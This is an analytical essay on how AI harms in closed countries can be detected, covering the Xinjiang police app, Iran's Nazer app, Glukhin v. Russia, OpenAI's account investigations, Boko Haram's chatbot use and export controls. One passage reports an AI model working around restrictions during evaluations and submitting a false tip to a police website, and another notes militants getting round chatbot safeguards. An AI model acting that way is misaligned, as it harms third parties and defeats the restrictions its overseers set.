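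Awkwardly, the companies have given themselves a month longer to adopt minimum standards than to hire the auditors. Each company will also hire its own auditor. Chinese cities had less influence over the firms that ran their air monitors, because the central government chose those firms, yet some cities still seem to have won them over.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying that the technical controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a sensible response to incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, and it protects companies, government bodies and the people whose data they hold. But an auditor could confirm that a model stayed within its permitted systems without checking whether it gave users dangerous medical advice or helped an agency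 refuse them benefits.

The government also tests some models itself. An executive order of June 2026 told a group led by the National Security Agency, an intelligence service, to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the framework's secrecy. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies, asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting laws and the public could hold the government to account. An intelligence service is well placed to test whether a model can attack computer networks, but it has much less experience of areas such as housing benefit.

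The rules for China's registers give great weight to political speech, while the American arrangements concentrate on models that break into other systems. Neither would do much to help a family that had lost its benefits because of a ministry's software.

### Logs that identify users

The records that let inspectors find harms also let a government watch users. To check whether a chatbot discourages people from seeing a doctor, an inspector has to read conversations about illness. A security officer could use the same log to find everyone who had asked about a banned protest. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers can replace names with codes or combine many users' data, but researchers have shown ways to re-identify people in such data. The words of a conversation may be enough to identify the user.

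Users who know about the logs may stop asking sensitive questions, which would make faults in the answers to those questions harder to find. In a closed country this would mainly affect subjects such as police conduct, where people most need reliable answers and have the fewest other sources.

Sampling reduces the danger. An inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in a thousand needs 2,995 conversations, without users' names, even if the chatbot holds ten million a day. Sampling welfare decisions is less intrusive still, because the ministry already holds the claimants' names and incomes and would learn little new from reviewing a few hundred files. A government that demands every conversation with the user's name attached wants far more than it needs to measure error rates. But the company still has to store the conversations for a while before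 anyone can sample them, and a government with the power to order a sample can usually obtain everything stored.

### Whose harms an inspector can find

Even an honest inspector with perfect records works for the government, and has nobody to report a harm to if the ruler intended it. Inspectors of the Moscow metro cameras that identified the protester Nikolay Glukhin would have found that the system worked as intended. An inspection could even make such a harm worse. If inspectors found that the cameras misidentified one person in twenty, and the police then bought better software, the police would stop fewer bystanders by mistake but catch more protesters.

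Inspectors may also find a harm that nobody corrects, as happened with many of the violations that China's pollution monitors recorded. In an open country, an audit office can publish its findings, and newspapers and opposition parties can use them to embarrass a minister. If the findings stay inside the government, the inspector's superiors can ignore them without consequence.

The reply is that rulers do not intend most of the harms their citizens suffer. In the air monitoring study, a central government learned, without any complaints, that its cities had misled it about a danger to millions of people. The government wanted accurate readings, which the cities had reasons to hide, and it could pay for equipment whose readings were harder to falsify.

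Patrols of AI could likewise catch failures by companies and local officials, though complaint channels already catch some of these. Patrols add most where victims cannot see the harm or are too few to worry anybody, like the forty disabled people in different counties whose allowances a program wrongly refused. An inspector sampling at random from a million welfare decisions would have to check about 75,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the forty. If the country makes only 2,000 decisions on that allowance, the inspector can sample from those alone and check about 150 for the same chance.

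The effect of inspection is hardest to predict when the faulty program comes from a national ministry. An inspector who finds 20,000 wrongful refusals helps a ruler who wanted the ministry to catch fraud, but threatens the policy of a ruler who mainly wanted to spend less on benefits. In the second case, the inspector may decide not to check the program again the next year.

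## Detecting harms from outside the country

When inspectors in a closed country stop looking for a harm and nobody there dares to report it, people abroad may still find out. Refugees talk to researchers, police software gets leaked, international courts hear cases, and AI developers can see what some of their users are doing. Researchers in Berlin can publish findings that would get them imprisoned in Beijing. But a person, a document or data must first leave the country, and the people who learn of the harm can seldom stop it.

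### The police app in Xinjiang

Since late 2016 the Chinese government has subjected the 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the north-western region of Xinjiang to mass detention and intense surveillance. Officials there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data about residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression* describes how the organisation studied the platform without entering Xinjiang.

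In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform. It hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer the app, or take it apart to work out what it does. From the code they recreated dozens of screens, and someone familiar with the app recognised them.

The screens showed what officers had to record, including a person's height to the centimetre and the colour of their car. They also showed which behaviour counted as suspicious, such as using any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, avoiding the front door, or not socialising with neighbours. Officers had to investigate people merely because a relative had obtained a new phone number. Victims could not have supplied these details because they did not know the criteria.

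The app also helped explain what victims had already reported. Former residents had told Human Rights Watch that officials asked whether they owned exercise equipment and how they kept in touch with family abroad. These questions had seemed bewildering, but the officials were apparently filling in the app's forms.

Human Rights Watch had no username or password and never connected to the platform's servers, so it had the forms but none of the data. It could not tell how many people the platform flagged, how many of them the police detained, or how often the platform was wrong by its own criteria. It is also uncertain how much of the system is AI. The state-owned company behind it had announced a program that would use big data to predict terrorism, but a clerk with a checklist could apply many of the criteria on the screens. The AI Incident Database, which is public, nevertheless holds a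 copy of the findings.

Human Rights Watch (2019) published its findings more than 17 months after the developer released that version of the app. The companies responsible had not answered its letter. Human Rights Watch saw "no way to hold the government or participating businesses accountable" inside China, where there are no independent courts or free press.

### People who left, and media in exile

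Interviews with people who have left a country can establish that a practice exists, but they reveal little about how common it is. The people a system harmed most may still be in detention, and those who got out know the system only as it was when they left. Human Rights Watch changed the names of its Xinjiang interviewees and withheld their ethnicity, their place of origin and where the interviews took place. This protected them and their families, but it also prevents others from checking their accounts.

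Media in exile can publish more quickly, but they need people at home to send them material. Iran has tried to cut off this supply. In July 2025 its intelligence ministry announced that 98 people had been summoned or arrested over links with Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based abroad, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). A law passed that October makes it a crime to share images or videos with foreign media. It also bans unlicensed satellite internet equipment such as Starlink, and a user can face the death penalty if a court considers them an "enemy agent", a term the law does not define.

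The authorities also punish the relatives of journalists abroad. Some relatives have lost their jobs, and security forces have detained others or raided their homes. To protect their families, many of the journalists have stopped contacting them. Since 2025, cuts in foreign funding have weakened exiled media further.

Even so, some evidence gets out. On 8 January 2026 Iran shut down the internet, mobile networks and landlines during mass protests. Three days later, videos of what appeared to be hundreds of body bags at a morgue near Tehran were circulating on social media. Evidence of AI harms is much harder to get out, because nobody can film an error such as a wrong match in a police database.

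### The UN mission on Iran

After the protests of 2022, the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran. By March 2025 the mission had collected more than 38,000 items of evidence and interviewed 287 people, according to its *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025). Part of the report concerns the technology Iran uses to make women cover their hair.

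The mission obtained a copy of Nazer, an app for the police and for members of the public whom the state has vetted. A user who sees an uncovered woman in a vehicle enters the licence plate, place and time. The app alerts the police, and the registered owner immediately receives a text message warning that the vehicle will be impounded if the owner ignores it. An update in September 2024 extended the app to taxis, public transport and ambulances.

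Nazer, as the mission describes it, is a fire alarm system that does not need AI, because a person spots the offence. The government arrests people for sending videos abroad, yet it has built a fast channel for reporting an offence it wants to hear about. This supports the view that alarms depend mainly on what the overseer wants to know.

The evidence about AI is thinner. Witnesses who see a camera can't see what the software does with the picture. The mission found that the state had used drones to check women's dress in Tehran and in the south of the country in April 2024. It reports only second-hand that a university in Tehran installed face recognition at its entrance gate that month.

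The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's. Iran has never let the mission into the country. By March 2026 the government had answered 12 of the mission's 44 requests for information, without supplying the underlying records. It also threatened the mission's members in writing. A UN hiring freeze kept the mission at or below 60 per cent of its planned staff, and at about 20 per cent for several months. For five months the mission had no English–Persian interpreter.

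The practice continued despite the publicity. Officials reported more than 97,500 warnings over dress during the Persian New Year holiday in 2025, and women in at least three provinces still received the text messages.

### Proving face recognition in Strasbourg

Moscow police arrested Nikolay Glukhin in 2019 after he protested on the metro, and he had to prove that they had used face recognition on him. Russian law did not require the police to record its use or tell him about it. *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) explains how the European Court of Human Rights dealt with this problem.

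The judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that the police had used facial recognition. The police had found pictures of the protest on a public Telegram channel. Nothing in the pictures identified Glukhin, yet the police had his name and address within two days, and their report attributed this only to "operational-search activities". According to Glukhin, the officers who arrested him in the metro a few days later told him that its cameras had recognised him. The court asked the Russian government whether this was true. The government did not answer, but it cited a decree that required metro cameras capable of identifying wanted people, which the judges took as an implicit admission.

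This is a sensible way to treat a government that holds all the evidence, since otherwise it could defeat any complaint by keeping no records. But the inference could be wrong, because an informer who recognised Glukhin could also have given the police his name within two days. It also doesn't show how often the cameras pick out the wrong person.

In Glukhin v. Russia, the judges relied partly on work by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project. It had counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained protesters after the event, and it noticed that police files hardly ever mentioned face recognition. The foreign court needed a group that could compare cases in Russia. If the government had silenced OVD-Info earlier, Glukhin would have had a weaker case.

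The court awarded him €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs. His fine for the protest had been about €283. The judgment became final in October 2023, but a Russian law of June 2022 bars the enforcement of any judgment that became final after 15 March 2022. Vaughan explains this law in *How to ensure the implementation of judgments*, a 2026 report for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, to which the court belongs, and calculates that Russia owes more than €3.3 billion in unpaid awards and interest.

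Someone the same cameras catch today could not take a case to the court as Glukhin did, because it can only examine Russian conduct up to 16 September 2022. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live face recognition that year. The judgment is probably more useful in countries that still obey the court. For example, a Hungarian could cite it when challenging the use of face recognition at a march.

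### What AI developers can see

Developers can detect some harms without a leak or a witness. A developer that runs a model on its own computers and offers it over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, can examine users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* shows how much a developer can learn from one account.

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to improve the wording of a progress report on the campaign, so the police had evidently gone ahead without its help.

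OpenAI saw other progress reports because the user had those edited too, and they described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, at home and abroad. One report put the number of operators in a single province at 300. Others described operators forging documents from an American court and posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident.

Some of the tactics turned complaint channels against the people who needed them. Operators claimed that they provoked Hui Bo, a dissident who posts on X, into arguing with them, then filed thousands of reports accusing him of breaking the platform's rules. The user suggested that some false reports against dissidents included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports about Hui, but X had restricted his account by late November. A platform that cannot tell real complaints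 from invented ones can silence people who raise an alarm.

OpenAI's investigators checked what they could, and found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms and a fake obituary of another dissident that matched the user's description. These matches make the rest more believable, but OpenAI accepts that it can't prove or disprove all the claims. The user had little reason to deceive ChatGPT, but officials writing to their superiors often exaggerate. The posts OpenAI found had attracted almost no attention, and the YouTube videos against Takaichi had at most four views each.

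The progress reports also suggest that most of the police's own AI work used open-weight models, such as the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on local machines. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer learning what for. As an invented example, suppose a police department does 90 per cent of its AI work this way, and the developer of a hosted model notices a tenth of the rest. The developer then sees 1 per cent of the department's AI work. It sees nothing of a system built within the country, such as the Xinjiang platform.

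Developers also tend to see plans rather than working systems. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, that used ChatGPT to plan surveillance and profile people. One banned user wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media monitoring tool, supposedly for a government client. IT Brew (2025) notes, however, that these users had not carried out the monitoring with ChatGPT. In June 2026 OpenAI described another group of accounts, probably Chinese, that had asked for help designing such systems.

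When a developer bans an account, the user loses one tool, but the developer can no longer see what the user is doing. The police officer who lost access to ChatGPT could still use DeepSeek.

Developers can be slow to notice even what their own models do. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use at the company. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic was examining its own model's behaviour, in a country open enough for the police to criticise it publicly. It is much harder for a developer to recognise a security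 officer's account among those of millions of strangers.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Interviews can also reveal dangerous uses that developers miss. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, who studies technology and terrorism, published research through the University of Cambridge on Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. They said both main factions used AI for weapons, tactics, security and reviews of past missions. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

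The fighters' use of the models was organised. According to ADF Magazine, Juelich found specialised units and internal training, and users had got around some of the models' safeguards.

In north-east Nigeria, war and fear are probably bigger obstacles to such research than censorship. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, but told reporters that the interviews still took a lot of trust-building (MCAC, *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026 with people who had already left the group, so the practices they described were older. The information took years to get out, but the OECD's incident monitor had an entry dated the day after the research became public.

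The OECD entry *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026) states as fact that AI "directly improved" the group's capabilities. The evidence is the memories of 27 former fighters, who may have exaggerated or misjudged what the chatbots contributed. Fighters from two rival factions agreed, which makes the general picture credible but doesn't show how much more dangerous AI made the group.

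According to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership, OpenAI replied that terrorist use breaks its rules, and Google and Anthropic said their models are designed to reject dangerous requests. But a fighter who hides the purpose of a question may look like a mechanic or a student. Extremists also share the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to researchers quoted by DW, so one account may have several users. Developers could use Juelich's interviews to decide which patterns to look for, then check their records to see how common those patterns are.

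Unlike the Xinjiang platform, these tools have developers who can change them from abroad. Iradukunda adds that such changes also benefit people elsewhere, since terrorists in other regions can exploit the same weaknesses in the same models.

### Suppliers and buyers

A government that ignores complaints may still need foreign parts, customers or investors. Human Rights Watch used public procurement notices to identify the supplier of the Xinjiang platform, and researchers can use similar records to find companies in countries where complaints have more effect.

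Export controls have produced the clearest response. In October 2019, five months after Human Rights Watch published its analysis of the app, the United States restricted exports to 28 Chinese police bodies and companies over abuses in Xinjiang. The companies included Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, and the face recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. The controls made American components harder to buy, but they did not dismantle the surveillance. Since 2021, EU exporters who learn that a surveillance product is intended for internal repression must tell the authorities, even if the product is not on a control list. This rule depends on exporters finding out about the intended use and reporting it.

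Corporate due-diligence law is of limited help in detecting these harms. The EU's directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their operations and supply chains. After amendments in early 2026, it will apply only from July 2029, and only to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion. It mainly covers suppliers. On the customer side it covers distribution, transport and storage, so how a police force uses the cameras it has bought is largely outside its scope.

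People can also complain to the national contact points that countries maintain under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. In 2020 the Society for Threatened Peoples, a campaign group, complained to the Swiss contact point about the bank UBS's links to Hikvision. The contact point agreed to take up part of the complaint. But contact points mainly mediate and cannot impose penalties. No such complaint appears to have changed an AI system in use in a closed country.

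### The school in Minab

In the cases so far, the closed country's own government caused the harm or failed to prevent it. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The UN mission cites a reported toll of more than 165 dead, most of them apparently schoolgirls. Newsweek later reported that about 120 children were killed. Iran shut down the internet the same day.

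There is good evidence that the American military used AI in the campaign, but no public evidence settles whether AI contributed to the choice of the target at Minab. Maven, an AI-based military system made by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Press reports citing American officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

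Iran's government had good reason to publicise the deaths, since its enemy had caused them. But neither Iranian officials nor the victims' families could see how the attackers chose their targets. American officials could, and some of them talked to journalists. Whether the public learns what the software did therefore depends more on civic space in the United States than in Iran. The same would be true of any AI system that one country uses against people in another. Secrecy in a relatively open country can also leave people in a closed one with no explanation.

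### What foreign detection costs, and who can act on it

The table compares how long it took for some of these harms to come to light, and what followed.

| Harm | Who established it | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang police app | Human Rights Watch | Over 17 months after that version appeared | American export controls |
| Nazer's extension to taxis and ambulances | UN mission | About six months | Text messages continued |
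| Face recognition against Glukhin | European Court of Human Rights | Nearly four years | Russian law rules out payment |
| Campaign against Takaichi | OpenAI | About four months | Account banned after the campaign had begun |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic | About two months | No live internet in Anthropic's internal evaluations |

The response was fastest and most complete where the developer could fix the problem itself. In the other cases, the people who discovered the problem did not control the system.

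People who supply the evidence take most of the risk. A published screenshot can identify its source. If it shows a version of a program that only twenty people could access, the police have twenty suspects. Foreign researchers can hide names, as Human Rights Watch did, or wait until a source has left the country, but waiting adds to the delay. Neither precaution protects a source's relatives when the authorities punish them without proof.

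Outsiders who detect harms also have their own motives. Iran's Foreign Ministry accuses a small number of Western countries of using the UN mission for political manipulation. American export controls on Chinese technology serve commercial and military rivalry as well as human rights. OpenAI introduced its findings about Chinese surveillance with an argument for "democratic AI", a cause that suits an American company with Chinese competitors. The findings can still be true. The UN mission also found that Israel had committed a war crime by bombing a prison in Tehran, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that the mission merely serves Iran's enemies.

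Lupia and McCubbins's model implies that who believes a finding depends partly on the motives of whoever reports it. Iranian officials regard the UN mission as hostile and refuse it the access it would need to prove its case to them. Foreign alarms may therefore convince others without convincing the government that could stop the harm. That government could also use them as a pretext to arrest more people for contact with foreigners.

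Exposure can even help the state it embarrasses, by adding to the belief that the state's AI sees everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore urge democracies and civil society groups to explain what such systems cannot do and to publicise their failures. An analysis like the one of the Xinjiang app can easily strengthen the belief in an all-seeing state instead, because it shows how much the police want to know but almost nothing about how often they get it wrong.

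Detecting harm from abroad is most useful when someone abroad also controls the system. Facebook could switch off its faulty Burmese translations from California, and the developers of the chatbots that Boko Haram used can strengthen their safeguards without asking anyone in Nigeria. When a ministry runs its own welfare algorithm, people abroad would struggle even to detect the harm. Claimants who are wrongly refused seldom become refugees, no exporter or chatbot developer sees their files, and the forms they receive look much like the forms sent to people who were correctly refused.
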